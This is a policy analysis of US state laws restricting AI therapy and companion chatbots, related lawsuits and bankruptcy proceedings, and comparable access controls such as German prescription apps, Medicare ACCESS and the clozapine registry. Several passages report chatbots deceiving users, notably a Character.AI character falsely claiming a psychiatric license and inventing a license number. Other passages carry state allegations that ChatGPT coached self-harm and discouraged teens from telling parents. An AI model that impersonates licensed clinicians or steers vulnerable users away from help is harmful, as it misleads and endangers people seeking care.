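*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Illinois, Nevada, Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Illinois and Nevada acted in 2025 and the other five in 2026. Most of the bans rely on a state's power to license mental health professionals, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026). Legislators take the rule that only licensed people may practice therapy and apply it to software.

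Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* prohibits anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. The act defines therapy as any service to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioral health. Licensed professionals may use AI for scheduling, billing and record keeping, and may have it draft treatment plans if they review and approve them. They may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect emotions or mental states.

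Rhode Island's law has almost the same list of prohibitions, and Vermont also restricts who may provide therapy. Maine's ban took effect on July 29, 2026, and makes it an unfair trade practice to offer AI therapy without a licensed professional. Colorado's took effect two weeks later, prohibiting AI therapy chatbots and restricting how psychologists, counselors, social workers and other therapists may use AI.

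The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) mainly regulates the product. It prohibits a company from stating or implying that its AI can provide professional mental health care, or calling it a therapist, counselor, psychiatrist or doctor. It also bans systems "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional care if a person did it, so a company can't avoid the law by adding a disclaimer. The bill limits clinicians' use of AI to administrative work and bars public schools from using it to do the mental health work of a school counselor, psychologist or social worker. Tennessee's law is closer to Nevada's than to Illinois's, because it focuses on how companies present their products.

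Utah allows therapy chatbots but regulates their disclosures, advertising and handling of data. *Governing AI for Mental Health* (Aldhalimi, 2026) compares Utah's law with those of Illinois, Nevada and New York. A chatbot in Utah must disclose that it is AI, and its maker may not sell identifiable health data. A company that adopts a set of safety measures, and describes how licensed professionals helped develop the product, gains a defense if the state accuses it of breaking the law. Aldhalimi objects that this makes the safety measures voluntary, and that the law doesn't define how much a professional must contribute.

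The table uses the Illinois and Nevada statutes, Aldhalimi's account of Utah, and Orrick's *Rhode Island*, a law firm's summary.

| State | What the law restricts | In force | Penalty | Main exemptions or defenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Who provides therapy | August 2025 | Up to $10,000 per violation | Religious counseling, peer support, public self-help materials |
| Rhode Island | Who provides therapy | June 22, 2026 | None specified; a court order or loss of license is likely | As in Illinois, plus research with patients' consent and AI from federal agencies |
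| Nevada | What the product claims and is programmed to do | July 1, 2025 | Up to $15,000 per violation | Self-help products that don't claim to offer professional care; administrative tools |
| Utah | Disclosure, advertising and data use | May 2025 | Up to $2,500 per violation | Defense for companies that adopt safety measures |

The self-help exemptions in Illinois and Nevada depend on what a product claims, much like the federal exemption for wellness products, and they leave many cases open. Rinehart (2025), in *Illinois Bans AI Therapy. Questions about Enforcement Remain*, asks whether the Illinois ban covers meditation apps that reduce stress or journals that track mood. Representative Bob Morgan, a sponsor of the ban, said residents would keep their relaxation and calming apps, according to *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), an announcement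 from IDFPR, the state agency that enforces the law. A chatbot that never mentions therapy but helps users challenge their negative thoughts is a harder case, because a court could reasonably call it either self-help or a service to improve mental health.

The Illinois law also has two gaps that are hard to defend. Its definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians, so the limits on using AI apply to a psychologist but not to a psychiatrist who treats the same patient. The law also makes no exception for products the FDA has authorized. If the FDA authorized a generative chatbot for mild depression, the maker would still risk a fine for offering it in Illinois, unless a court decided that federal law took priority.

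### How the laws treat mild and severe illness

The Illinois and Nevada acts contain no severity threshold, list of permitted diagnoses or rule for suicidal users, so a chatbot that treats mild depression is as unlawful as one that treats psychosis. Because Illinois bases fines partly on the degree of harm, the state could fine a company more heavily for harming a suicidal user, but only after the harm had occurred.

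The Nevada law comes closest to separating mild from severe cases in its public information campaign. The state's health division must publish advice on using AI for mental health, which may include when someone should see a professional instead. It must also tell people in a crisis where to find free or low-cost help. This is sensible, but people must still judge for themselves how ill they are.

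A ban without such a distinction can block closely supervised use of a chatbot while allowing unsupervised use. Suppose the two invented patients live in Illinois. The accountant has severe but stable depression and sees a physician every two weeks. The rules for licensed professionals don't apply to physicians, but a company still can't offer her a therapy chatbot unless a licensed professional conducts the treatment. If she saw a psychologist instead, the psychologist couldn't let the chatbot have therapeutic conversations with her between appointments, even while reading every message. The young man, who has stopped taking his bipolar medication, can talk to ChatGPT all night without supervision.

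Illinois's rule on emotions makes supervision even harder. A psychologist may not allow AI to "detect emotions or mental states", and Rhode Island has the same prohibition. On a plain reading, this covers software that scans a client's messages for signs of suicidal intent, along with other monitoring that would let a clinician notice when someone's condition changes. Lawmakers may have been thinking instead of software that supposedly reads sadness from a face.

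A flat ban is easier to enforce because an investigator only has to establish that a product offers therapy. A law that allowed chatbots only for mild depression would need somebody to check who was mildly depressed, and people with more serious conditions could still get through the screening.

Trials of therapy chatbots have mostly found benefits in mild to moderate depression and anxiety, so a flat ban withholds the product from the people for whom the evidence is best, as well as from people in a crisis. Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* criticizes the Nevada law for this reason, arguing that it could deny residents a safe and effective new treatment. Nicholas Jacobson of the Therabot team made a related complaint about Illinois to the Associated Press, saying the state had no clear pathway for a developer to show that an app is safe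 and effective (*US regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape*, The Star, 2025). An FDA indication can widen when a company runs a new trial, but the Illinois act's restrictions stay the same even if a trial goes well. Rhode Island's research exemption is an improvement because it lets scientists run the trial, but a company still couldn't sell the product if the trial succeeded.

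Some supporters of the bans think the question doesn't depend on trials. Mario Treto, who heads the Illinois agency, told the Associated Press that therapy requires empathy, clinical judgment and ethical responsibility, which AI can't truly replicate. Showing that a chatbot lowers PHQ-9 scores would not answer that objection. The agency's announcement also lists protecting the jobs of the state's behavioral health providers as an aim. That aim doesn't invalidate the safety concerns, but it helps explain why the law restricts supervised chatbots as tightly as unsupervised ones.

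Kyle Hillman, who lobbied for the Illinois and Nevada bills on behalf of social workers, distinguished between sadness and serious mental health problems, which the laws do not. He told the Associated Press that not everyone who feels sad needs a therapist, but that offering a bot to people with real mental health problems or suicidal thoughts because therapists are scarce was a privileged position. His view is close to the argument for a population limit, which would permit software for ordinary sadness and mild symptoms and require a human for the rest.

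### Companion-chatbot laws

A companion chatbot offers an ongoing, humanlike relationship, usually for friendship or emotional support rather than treatment. Because its maker doesn't claim to provide therapy, a licensing law may not cover it. Some states have therefore written separate rules that apply regardless of what the maker claims about health.

New York's law took effect in November 2025. According to Aldhalimi, operators must tell users they are talking to AI at the start of an interaction (at most once a day) and every three hours during long use. They must also have a safety protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 for each day of violation, or about $5.5 million for a full year. A penalty that size could bankrupt a small company but would have little effect on a very large one.

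Rhode Island's companion law will require self-harm protocols and recurring notices that the user is talking to a machine starting on January 1, 2027, and annual reports from operators to the attorney general starting on July 1, 2027, according to Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026). The reports could be the most useful part of the law if they include how often operators detected a risk and what they did next, because outsiders currently have to rely on figures that companies choose to publish.

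These laws sort users by how acute their need is. The operator has to respond differently to someone who mentions suicide, whether their depression score is 7 or 21. That fits the evidence better than a severity cut-off would. But a referral is a weak limit, since the suicidal user sees a hotline number and can keep talking to the same chatbot.

The laws also focus on suicide and self-harm, which leaves out much of what can go wrong in psychosis and mania. Suppose the invented young man becomes manic and talks to a companion chatbot in New York from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. He would see a notice that the chatbot is AI at the start and every three hours after that. If he spent the night planning to empty his savings account and never mentioned harming himself, the law would not require the operator to refer him to anyone.

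### Utah's agreement with ElizaChat

Utah has also tried a more selective approach. A 2024 law created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can sign agreements that temporarily relax the rules for a company testing a new product. Each agreement must limit how the company uses the technology, including the number and types of users, and specify safeguards. The office signed its first agreement with ElizaChat, which makes a mental health chatbot for teenagers and planned to offer it through schools.

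An agreement of this kind can limit the population served, because the state and the company negotiate who may use the product before anyone uses it. It can also be tighter than a statute. The office could start with a few schools, look at what happened, and then let the company expand or make it stop, all more quickly than a legislature could amend a law. A school, unlike an app store, also has adults on site who know the students and can call a parent or take a child to see a counselor.

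The agreement is a less convincing example of matching a tool to simple needs because it selects users mainly by age and by where they get the app. Teenagers are also the group for whom the FDA's advisers wanted the strictest precautions. A school will have students with exam nerves and students who are planning suicide, and both might use the app. Whether they receive supervised care depends on whether the school has someone free to respond. Nevada, by contrast, barred public schools from using AI to do a counselor's mental health work.

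Other states also can't tell from Utah's softer penalties whether the chatbot helps. To judge whether to copy the arrangement, they would need Utah to publish how many students used the chatbot, how many it passed to a human, how quickly someone responded, and how the students fared compared with similar students who didn't have the app.

### Apps that left or changed their wording

Slingshot AI advertised its chatbot, Ash, as the first AI designed for therapy. The Illinois governor signed the ban on August 1, 2025, and within two weeks the company had blocked users in the state. In a message that Rinehart quotes, Slingshot told them that Illinois was still working out its policy on such services and that the company had decided not to operate there in the meantime. By September, the company was urging people to email their legislators and arguing that the law had banned apps like Ash while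 leaving unregulated chatbots free to cause harm.

The threat of a fine was enough to make Slingshot leave Illinois before the state could have held a hearing and imposed one. The act doesn't define what counts as one violation. If each user counted as one, a thousand users in Illinois could mean $10 million in fines, which is enough reason for a young company to leave. The block applied to everyone in the state, whatever their condition. It may have protected some people who were too ill for the app, but it also took the app away from people with mild symptoms and didn't connect either group to a therapist.

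Earkick stayed in Illinois but changed how it described its chatbot. In September 2025 its website replaced "empathetic AI counselor" with "chatbot for self care". Karin Andrea Stephan, the chief executive, told the Associated Press that the company had at first avoided calling the chatbot a therapist, then adopted the word when users put it in their reviews, because it helped people find the app. Stephan said the company doesn't diagnose anyone and found much of the Illinois law "very muddy". The chatbot encourages users to see a therapist if they get worse, and they can set up a panic button that calls someone they trust, but Stephan said the chatbot was never designed to prevent suicide.

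Earkick's new wording may be more honest, and fewer people may now mistake the panda for a clinician. But a new sentence on the website changes nothing for a suicidal user who already has the app. Ash and Earkick responded to the same law in opposite ways, and neither response depended on how safe the product was.

Ash also left the United Kingdom, which has no ban on AI therapy. According to a 2026 presentation by Megan Coder of the Society for Digital Mental Health, Slingshot launched Ash there in July 2025 and withdrew it in January 2026, after months of discussion with regulators. Its chief executive told users that there was no clear regulatory pathway for "wellbeing products like ours". The dispute fits the British rules described earlier, which treat an app for low mood as a wellbeing product until its functions or its users suggest that it is treating an illness. Coder attributes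 the exit to regulatory ambiguity, not a safety failure. That is plausible, but the account relies heavily on Slingshot, which would be unlikely to disclose any doubts regulators had about Ash's safety.

Slingshot surveyed its British users after the withdrawal. About 27% had turned to general-purpose AI, and 26% were going without support. The company has an interest in this result, and Coder's slides don't say how many people answered. Even so, few users probably moved to a therapist, because cost and waiting lists are among the reasons people try such apps.

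Woebot closed its app on June 30, 2025, before any state ban took effect. Its founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for authorization. Woebot was one of the most cautious products on the market. It screened users on entry, offered crisis referrals, and used replies that people had written in advance. Its closure is evidence against the idea that regulation removes the riskiest products first. Commercial trouble may also have contributed, since it is hard to sell a scripted chatbot when ChatGPT is free.

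### Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI

Character.AI lets users create characters and talk to those made by others. It has more than 20 million monthly users and more than 18 million characters, some of which present themselves as doctors or therapists. In the summer of 2025, a coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America asked regulators in every state and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate such characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio. The federation's *Illinois Passes Commonsense Controls on Use of AI in Mental Health Care* (2025) describes characters that impersonated licensed therapists, invented license numbers and falsely promised confidentiality.

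Pennsylvania sued on May 1, 2026. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), an investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, described as a doctor of psychiatry. He told Emilie he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. Emilie mentioned depression, offered to book an assessment and indicated it could judge whether medication would help. When he asked about credentials, it claimed to have a Pennsylvania medical license and gave a false number. Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April.

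Pennsylvania based its case on its Medical Practice Act, which has long made it unlawful to practice medicine without a license, so it didn't need to pass a new law about AI. It wants a court order to stop the unlicensed practice, and it doesn't have to show that anyone was harmed. That makes this kind of case much easier to prove than one about a death, where a family has to show that the chatbot contributed to it.

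The case is limited because it concerns only a false identity. If Character.AI stopped every character from claiming a license, no users would be kept out, and Emilie could still discuss depression with a suicidal user. The false credential does matter, because someone who believes they have seen a psychiatrist may not look for a real one.

The suit also did little to deter other companies in its first weeks. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reports on a test of other companion and role-playing chatbots about a month later. Characters on five sites, Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI, gave false Pennsylvania license numbers when a reporter asked. The reporter sometimes had to write the character description to get a doctor, so not every site was advertising fake physicians. But a filter that blocks invented license numbers is one of the simpler safeguards a company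 could build, and these companies had just seen a competitor sued for lacking one.

In 2025, after private lawsuits, Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations. The mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations on the site, had sued the company in October 2024. According to Coder, the chatbot had drawn him into sexual role-play and presented itself as a licensed therapist. The company and Google agreed to settle the case in January 2026. Of all the changes described here, the under-18 restriction did most to limit access for a vulnerable group. It excludes people by age, so it covers a 16-year-old who wants to write stories but not a 30-year-old with psychosis.

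### The bankruptcy and the users' records

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. It blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Litigation probably hurt the company too, but the filing is not evidence that regulators shut it down. KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* (2026) reported that the company planned to keep the platform running while it looked for a buyer and to wind it down if it found none.

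Two days later, 40 attorneys general filed a notice asking the court to protect users in any sale. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) explains that the restrictions on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them. Nobody outside a company can enforce a population limit that exists only as company policy, and the limit may not survive a change of owner.

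The states also worried about the conversations themselves. Giella (2026) reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the proposed sale covered the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, about a tenth of them registered to minors. Users had written about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, often to characters posing as therapists. The records also included risk scores Character.AI had assigned to users it had flagged. At the states' urging, the court ordered the appointment of a privacy ombudsman to review the sale.

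As those risk scores show, a company that checks whether users are too ill for its product creates a list of people who probably are, and creditors can sell that list. A user who knew this would have good reason to hide suicidal thoughts during screening. A law that requires screening should also require the company to delete the results, or at least bar it from passing them to a buyer for other purposes.

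The company announced the outcome of the auction on December 2. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, backed by a New York investment firm, bid more than $32 million for the platform and plans to keep it running, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney will pay $20 million for other assets, including a license to some of the technology. The new owner will receive adult users' accounts and chats, but not the accounts or data of users under 18. This protects the minors the company knows about, but a 15-year-old who signed up as a 20-year-old may still have their chats transferred. The court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for December 7 and 8.

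The sale may also complicate Pennsylvania's case. The state sued Character Technologies, not the buyer, and the company asked to sell its assets free of existing claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If Emilie keeps claiming to be a psychiatrist under the new owner, Pennsylvania might have to sue again.

### The suits against OpenAI and the FTC's inquiry

The FTC opened inquiries into seven chatbot companies in September 2025, after lawsuits over users who had lost touch with reality or died by suicide. It asked the companies, which included OpenAI, Character.AI and the owners of Facebook, Google and Snapchat, how they measure, test and monitor harm to children and teenagers. The inquiries covered general-purpose products, which the therapy bans mostly miss, but they defined the group at risk by age and left out adults with psychosis or mania. They also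 don't oblige a company to change who can use its chatbot. The answers could still matter in later lawsuits, where internal records of how many users a company knew to be at risk would be valuable evidence.

Eight states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each filed in its own courts under its consumer protection law. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves, while pretending to be compassionate (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). Arizona alleges that the chatbot sometimes discourages teenagers from telling parents, friends or the authorities what they have told it. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states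 over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026).

Florida had already sued OpenAI in June and British Columbia in September, and there are dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Seven of the eight states have Republican attorneys general, and the group is far smaller than the 42 attorneys general who took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta. More states may join, as nearly all eventually did against Meta.

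OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for young people and would keep improving them. It said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it. These figures are reassuring about the typical teenager but not about those the states are worried about. If one teenager in a hundred talked to ChatGPT for five hours a day and the rest for ten minutes, the average would still be under 13 minutes.

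The suits have not yet changed who can use ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced its teen version in August, after Florida sued and before the eight states did, so legal pressure may have contributed, but the company had other reasons to act. A settlement could go further. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram, ending a trial and settling the claims of nearly every state. Judging by that case, states are more likely to win better safeguards for minors than a rule about severe mental illness. A judge can order a company to check ages or alert parents, but OpenAI could not keep out everyone with bipolar disorder without identifying which users have it.

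### Do the rules bind the wrong products?

Makers of therapy chatbots argue that regulators punish the companies that take mental health seriously. Derrick Hull, who works on clinical research at Slingshot, complained that regulators were applying pressure in the wrong places. The wording of the laws gives him some support. Nevada bans systems that a company has specifically programmed to provide care, and Illinois exempts self-help products that don't purport to offer therapy. These laws plainly cover a company that hires psychologists, trains its chatbot on CBT and describes it accurately, but they probably don't cover a company whose general-purpose chatbot does the same thing. Users in Illinois lost access to Slingshot's chatbot, Ash, but could still use ChatGPT.

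OpenAI now faces suits from nine US states and a Canadian province, which could cost it much more than a $10,000 fine. In 2025, makers of general-purpose chatbots faced almost no consequences. Laws on companion chatbots also apply to products that make no medical claims, although the maker of a general assistant could dispute whether it counts as a companion.

Bans and lawsuits still affect developers differently. Slingshot can't make Ash legal in Illinois by making it safer, because the law prohibits providing therapy without a licensed professional. OpenAI can reduce its legal risk by improving its safeguards, and it can keep serving users while the cases are in court. Lawsuits also tend to follow serious harm, whereas a ban applies before anyone has used the product. As a result, a cautious developer has a reason to avoid the word "therapy", skip the clinical trial and sell a friendly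 general assistant. A law that allowed tested products for a stated group of users, and required crisis safeguards for every chatbot, would remove much of that incentive.

Purpose-built products don't necessarily deserve lighter treatment. Marketing a product as therapy encourages ill people to rely on it and perhaps to put off seeing a clinician, so it is fair to ask its maker for more evidence. Common Sense Media also found that some therapy apps are no safer than ChatGPT. The makers' argument is a better reason to give such products a way to earn approval, which Illinois lacks, than to exempt them from the rules.

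Federal policy could make the imbalance worse. In December 2025 an executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws that interfere with federal priorities. Aldhalimi thinks the laws in Utah, New York and Nevada could become targets, particularly if the task force considers their safety requirements excessive. States have a much stronger claim to decide who may practice therapy than to decide how software behaves, because they have always licensed the professions. The task force therefore has less to attack in the therapy bans, although Rinehart notes that a free-speech challenge to them is possible. If the task force succeeded against New York's companion law, operators there would no longer have to refer suicidal users to help, while Illinois could continue to ban Ash.

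## Do access controls work, and where do excluded people go?

Health care already ties some treatments to particular patients. The strictest recent example, a US registry for the drug clozapine, was hard to get around because pharmacists held the drug and could check a blood test before handing it over. Germany's control on health apps is much easier to get around, and in 2022 about a fifth of prescriptions for one depression app went to people outside its target group. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people and some disabled people, controls only what it pays for. Any of these controls would be weaker for chatbots, because a person refused by one chatbot can open another within a minute. Nobody has reliable figures on how many people do that.

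### Germany's apps on prescription

Germany's public health insurers have paid for approved health apps since 2020. The Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices (BfArM) reviews each app and lists the app's contraindications and the diagnoses it covers in a public directory. According to GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), the insurers' national association, a doctor or psychotherapist prescribes the app, the patient sends the prescription to their insurer, and the insurer replies with an activation code that unlocks it. The maker can bill the insurer only after the patient enters the code. People who already have a suitable diagnosis can apply to the insurer without a prescription.

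These steps don't take long. In 2025 the median patient sent in the prescription within two working days, the median insurer issued the code in one, and the median patient entered it four working days later. About 18% of the codes issued since 2020 have never been used.

The depression app deprexis has limits much like those proposed for chatbots. For one or two hours a week, it leads adults through simulated dialogues based on CBT. Its *Overview for healthcare professionals* defines the app's patients by codes from ICD-10, the international list of diagnoses.

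| | ICD-10 code | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | F32.0, F32.1, F32.2 | Mild, moderate or severe depressive episode |
| Covered | F33.0, F33.1, F33.2 | Recurrent depression, at the same three levels |
| Contraindicated | F20, F23, F25 | Schizophrenia, acute psychotic disorders, schizoaffective disorders |
| Contraindicated | F31 | Bipolar disorder |
| Contraindicated | R45.8 | Other mood symptoms, such as acute suicidality |

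Patients with severe depression can use deprexis, but those who have psychosis or mania, or are in immediate danger, cannot. The covered diagnosis codes also leave out F32.3, severe depression with psychotic symptoms. The rules therefore correctly allow the accountant from the first section to use deprexis and exclude the young man with bipolar disorder, provided that the doctor knows about his diagnosis. According to the maker's deprexis information sheet, clinicians may prescribe the app on a reasonable suspicion of depression, so a doctor can start a patient on it before confirming the diagnosis.

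Germany restricts some health apps by severity of illness, though not always in the direction that proposals for chatbots assume. BfArM at first permanently listed Selfapy's online depression course for moderate depression but not for mild. It added mild depression later because the evidence for those patients came later, from a randomized trial that showed a benefit, according to Selfapy's *BfArM bestätigt medizinischen Nutzen von Depressionskurs*.

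### How often do prescriptions miss the target group?

People redeemed about 695,000 app codes in 2025, 63% more than the year before, and 22,600 of them were for deprexis. Family doctors write about 53% of deprexis prescriptions, psychiatrists 21% and psychotherapists 12%. So the person checking eligibility is most often a family doctor, who may know the patient well but has limited time and many other conditions to think about.

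The insurer BARMER (2024) used its billing records to see how well doctors kept to the limits. For each 2022 prescription, it checked the patient's recorded diagnoses over the four quarters ending with the quarter of the prescription. It counted a prescription as outside the target group if the patient had no covered diagnosis, had a contraindication or was the wrong age. Janke (2024) lists the results in *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen*, a presentation for BARMER.

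| App | Condition | Prescriptions outside the target group |
|---|---|---|
| Kalmeda | Tinnitus | 4% |
| deprexis | Depression | 20.4% |
| Selfapy | Depression | 30.2% |
| zanadio | Obesity | 37.5% |
| somnio | Insomnia | 39.9% |
| Oviva Direkt | Obesity | 40.4% |
| Vivira | Back pain | 41% |

Kalmeda does so well partly because it has no contraindications, so a doctor is unlikely to prescribe it wrongly to an adult with tinnitus. Vivira has several, and of the people outside its target group who received it, nearly 60% had a contraindication on record and 46% had no covered diagnosis (some had both). Doctors prescribe outside a limit more often when the limit has more criteria, which is a problem for anyone who wants to define a chatbot's population by severity, acuity, other illnesses and social circumstances together.

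The insurer's approval step stopped almost nobody. BARMER approved 99.1% of the Vivira prescriptions inside the target group and 98.3% of those outside it. German app prescriptions don't state a diagnosis, and insurers may not collect it, as GKV-Spitzenverband complains. BARMER could find the mismatches in its records afterwards but could not use them to stop a prescription. According to Janke, BARMER checks indications and contraindications only when people apply directly, and direct applications produced 6.1% of the deprexis codes redeemed in 2025.

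Billing records are an imperfect guide to who is ill, so 20.4% is not the share of deprexis patients who should never have had it. For someone with ordinary moderate depression, a busy doctor might record "depressive episode, unspecified", which is not a covered code. Janke asks makers to bring their indications closer to how doctors code. The result also depends on how far back diagnoses are counted. When BARMER counted only those from the same quarter as the prescription, the share of Vivira's off-target patients with a contraindication fell from about 60% to 44%.

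If the 2022 rate still held in 2025, people outside the target group redeemed about 4,600 deprexis activation codes that year. A missing diagnosis code would probably do most of them no harm. An overlooked bipolar diagnosis is more serious, but Janke's figure for deprexis doesn't separate the two. The records also don't show undiagnosed bipolar disorder.

Many clinicians don't consult the rules they are supposed to apply. BARMER reported that, of 1,000 German doctors and psychotherapists surveyed in late 2023, 45% had never used BfArM's directory, 44% had prescribed no app in the previous 12 months, and a third rated their own knowledge of the subject as poor. GKV-Spitzenverband wants the prescription form to include a line for the diagnosis, which would at least make the prescriber think about the indication. It would help less with contraindications, since a doctor could truthfully write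 "moderate depression" for a patient who also has a psychotic disorder.

Some patients avoid their own doctor. GKV-Spitzenverband describes "prescription services" that app makers run with telemedicine companies. The customer fills in a short online questionnaire and goes straight to a video appointment with whichever doctor is available, who issues a certificate for the insurer. Some makers also write to a patient's practice on the patient's behalf, enclosing a certificate with the app's name already filled in. In November 2025 a court in Brandenburg held that such material can amount to advertising, but the ruling is not final.

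The insurers pay for these apps and want to pay for fewer, so their account of the makers' tactics is not neutral. The practice also seems to matter more for obesity apps than for depression apps. About 20% of codes for Oviva Direkt, the best-selling obesity app, came through direct applications, more than three times the share for the depression app deprexis. Still, a company selling a therapy chatbot would have the same reason to connect its customers with a doctor who is quick and likely to agree, and the patients most likely to need one are those whose own doctor has refused.

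### What Medicare pays for

Unlike the German code, which unlocks the software, Medicare's rules only determine who gets paid. The law firm Sidley's *U.S. FDA and CMS Actions on Generative AI-Enabled Mental Health Devices* (2025) notes that the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, recently created payment codes for digital mental health treatment. Payment depends on FDA clearance, which limits it to products with a stated indication. The FDA reviews the product and a clinician assesses the patient, while Medicare receives little information beyond the claim.

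Wellness and general-purpose chatbots can't qualify for public funding. This keeps public money from going to untested products, but patients can still use them. A 70-year-old with severe depression can use ChatGPT for free without telling her doctor. For someone who can't afford a cleared app, the payment rule restricts access to the tested product while leaving the untested one available.

CMS is also trying a different way of paying. Its ACCESS model covers technology-supported care for chronic conditions, including depression and anxiety. The model began on July 5, 2026, according to the software company Videra Health. *‘The economics just don’t work’*, an article in Becker's Behavioral Health, reports that it will run until June 2036 and that critics doubt it pays enough. CMS determines eligibility by diagnosis, using a published list of depression and anxiety codes (CMS's *ACCESS Behavioral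 Health (BH) Track Qualifying Diagnoses* (2026)). Patients can join through a doctor's referral or enroll directly with a participating organization, according to CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions*.

ACCESS does more than the German system to keep a clinician informed after treatment starts. Participating organizations send the patient's doctor updates that include measures such as the PHQ-9 score, and the doctor can bill Medicare for reviewing an update and acting on it (CMS's *ACCESS for Primary Care Providers and Referring Clinicians*). If the doctor reads the updates, a patient who was suitable at the start but later gets much worse has a fair chance of being noticed.

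The organization that enrolls patients is the weak point, because its income depends on their outcomes. Healthie's *Medicare's New ACCESS Model*, from a company that sells software to providers, says that CMS pays half the money during the care period and withholds the other half, and that this track measures outcomes with the PHQ-9 and GAD-7. The effect on patient selection depends on how CMS scores the results. A target of finishing below 10 on the PHQ-9 would make someone who starts at 12 more attractive than someone who starts at 22. A target of falling by 5 points would favor the person who starts at 22 over someone who starts at 6 and has almost no room to improve.

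Limbic, the company behind the CBT app and the NHS intake chatbot, is already offering to handle enrollment. It makes the offer in *Close your behavioral health gap. At no cost to your ACO* to accountable care organizations, which are groups of doctors and hospitals that share responsibility for the cost of their Medicare patients. Limbic would find the patients itself and charge the groups nothing. It may do this well, and many people with untreated depression would never come forward without such a search. But a company that finds, enrolls and treats patients, and earns money when their scores fall, should not be the only one checking whether they belong in the program.

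The FDA has linked ACCESS to a pilot called TEMPO, which includes behavioral health. Selected makers can supply devices for ACCESS patients before the FDA has authorized them, while collecting data on the results. Because the FDA has not yet reviewed an indication for these products, the choice of which patients receive them depends more on the list of diagnosis codes and the participating organization's judgment. TEMPO could therefore bring a generative therapy chatbot to Medicare patients before the FDA has authorized an indication for any such chatbot.

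### The clozapine registry

Clozapine treats severe schizophrenia in people whom other drugs have not helped. It is generally considered the most effective antipsychotic, and it lowers the risk of suicide more than others do, according to The Medical Letter. It can also cause severe neutropenia, a severe drop in certain white blood cells that leaves patients vulnerable to fatal infections. From 2015 until 2025, the FDA allowed it to be supplied only under a central registry.

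Pharmacists enforced the control on clozapine by verifying enrollment and the patient's blood count before dispensing the drug. Prescribers, pharmacies and patients all had to enroll. Patients had blood tests every week at first, then every two weeks and then monthly, and the results went into a database that pharmacists could consult (HealthDay's *FDA Makes Access to Clozapine Easier for Patients With Schizophrenia* (2025)).

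This is a much stronger design than an activation code. A laboratory measures the white cells, so patients can't pass the check by giving false answers, as they can with a questionnaire about suicidal thoughts. The pharmacist sees the latest result each time and keeps the drug behind the counter, and a patient who is turned away can't get a free substitute from an app store. But the registry checked for only one danger. Clozapine can also cause seizures, serious heart problems and very low blood pressure, and a normal white cell count does not rule out any of them.

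It is hard to say how many deaths the registry prevented. Blood tests catch neutropenia early, when doctors can still stop the drug, but doctors could order the tests without a registry. The registry helped only when a doctor would have skipped the test if the pharmacist had not insisted on a result. FDA (2025) reviewed 20 years of data from several health systems but did not estimate in its announcement how often that happened. It concluded that the risk of neutropenia is highest in the first months and never reaches zero, and that prescribers understand it far better now than when the drug came out in 1989.

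The registry burdened patients who needed the drug. In November 2024, patients and caregivers told the FDA's advisers that it could get in the way of treatment. For example, if a man who has taken clozapine safely for six years has his blood drawn on a Friday and the result doesn't reach the database before the pharmacy closes, he may go without an antipsychotic for the weekend even though his blood is fine. Clozapine protects against suicide, so delays like this can also lead to deaths that would not appear in any count of neutropenia cases.

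The advisers agreed that doctors should continue the blood tests but thought they no longer needed to document them through the registry. The FDA announced in February 2025 that it would end the program and removed it on June 13. *FDA Announces Elimination of Clozapine REMS* (Psychiatric News, 2025) reports that the announcement followed a long advocacy effort. The boxed warning and the recommended testing schedule remain. Prescribers are now solely responsible for deciding whether the drug is appropriate (Kuntz, *FDA Officially Eliminates Clozapine REMS*, 2025), and a pharmacy can dispense it without knowing the patient's blood count.

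A registry can lose its value even if the danger stays the same, because it prevents fewer deaths once most doctors test without being told to. Every patient still carries the burden. With therapy chatbots, by contrast, clinicians have little experience of who is at risk. That is a reason to start with tighter controls and also to set a date for reviewing them, since clozapine patients had to campaign for years to have theirs removed.

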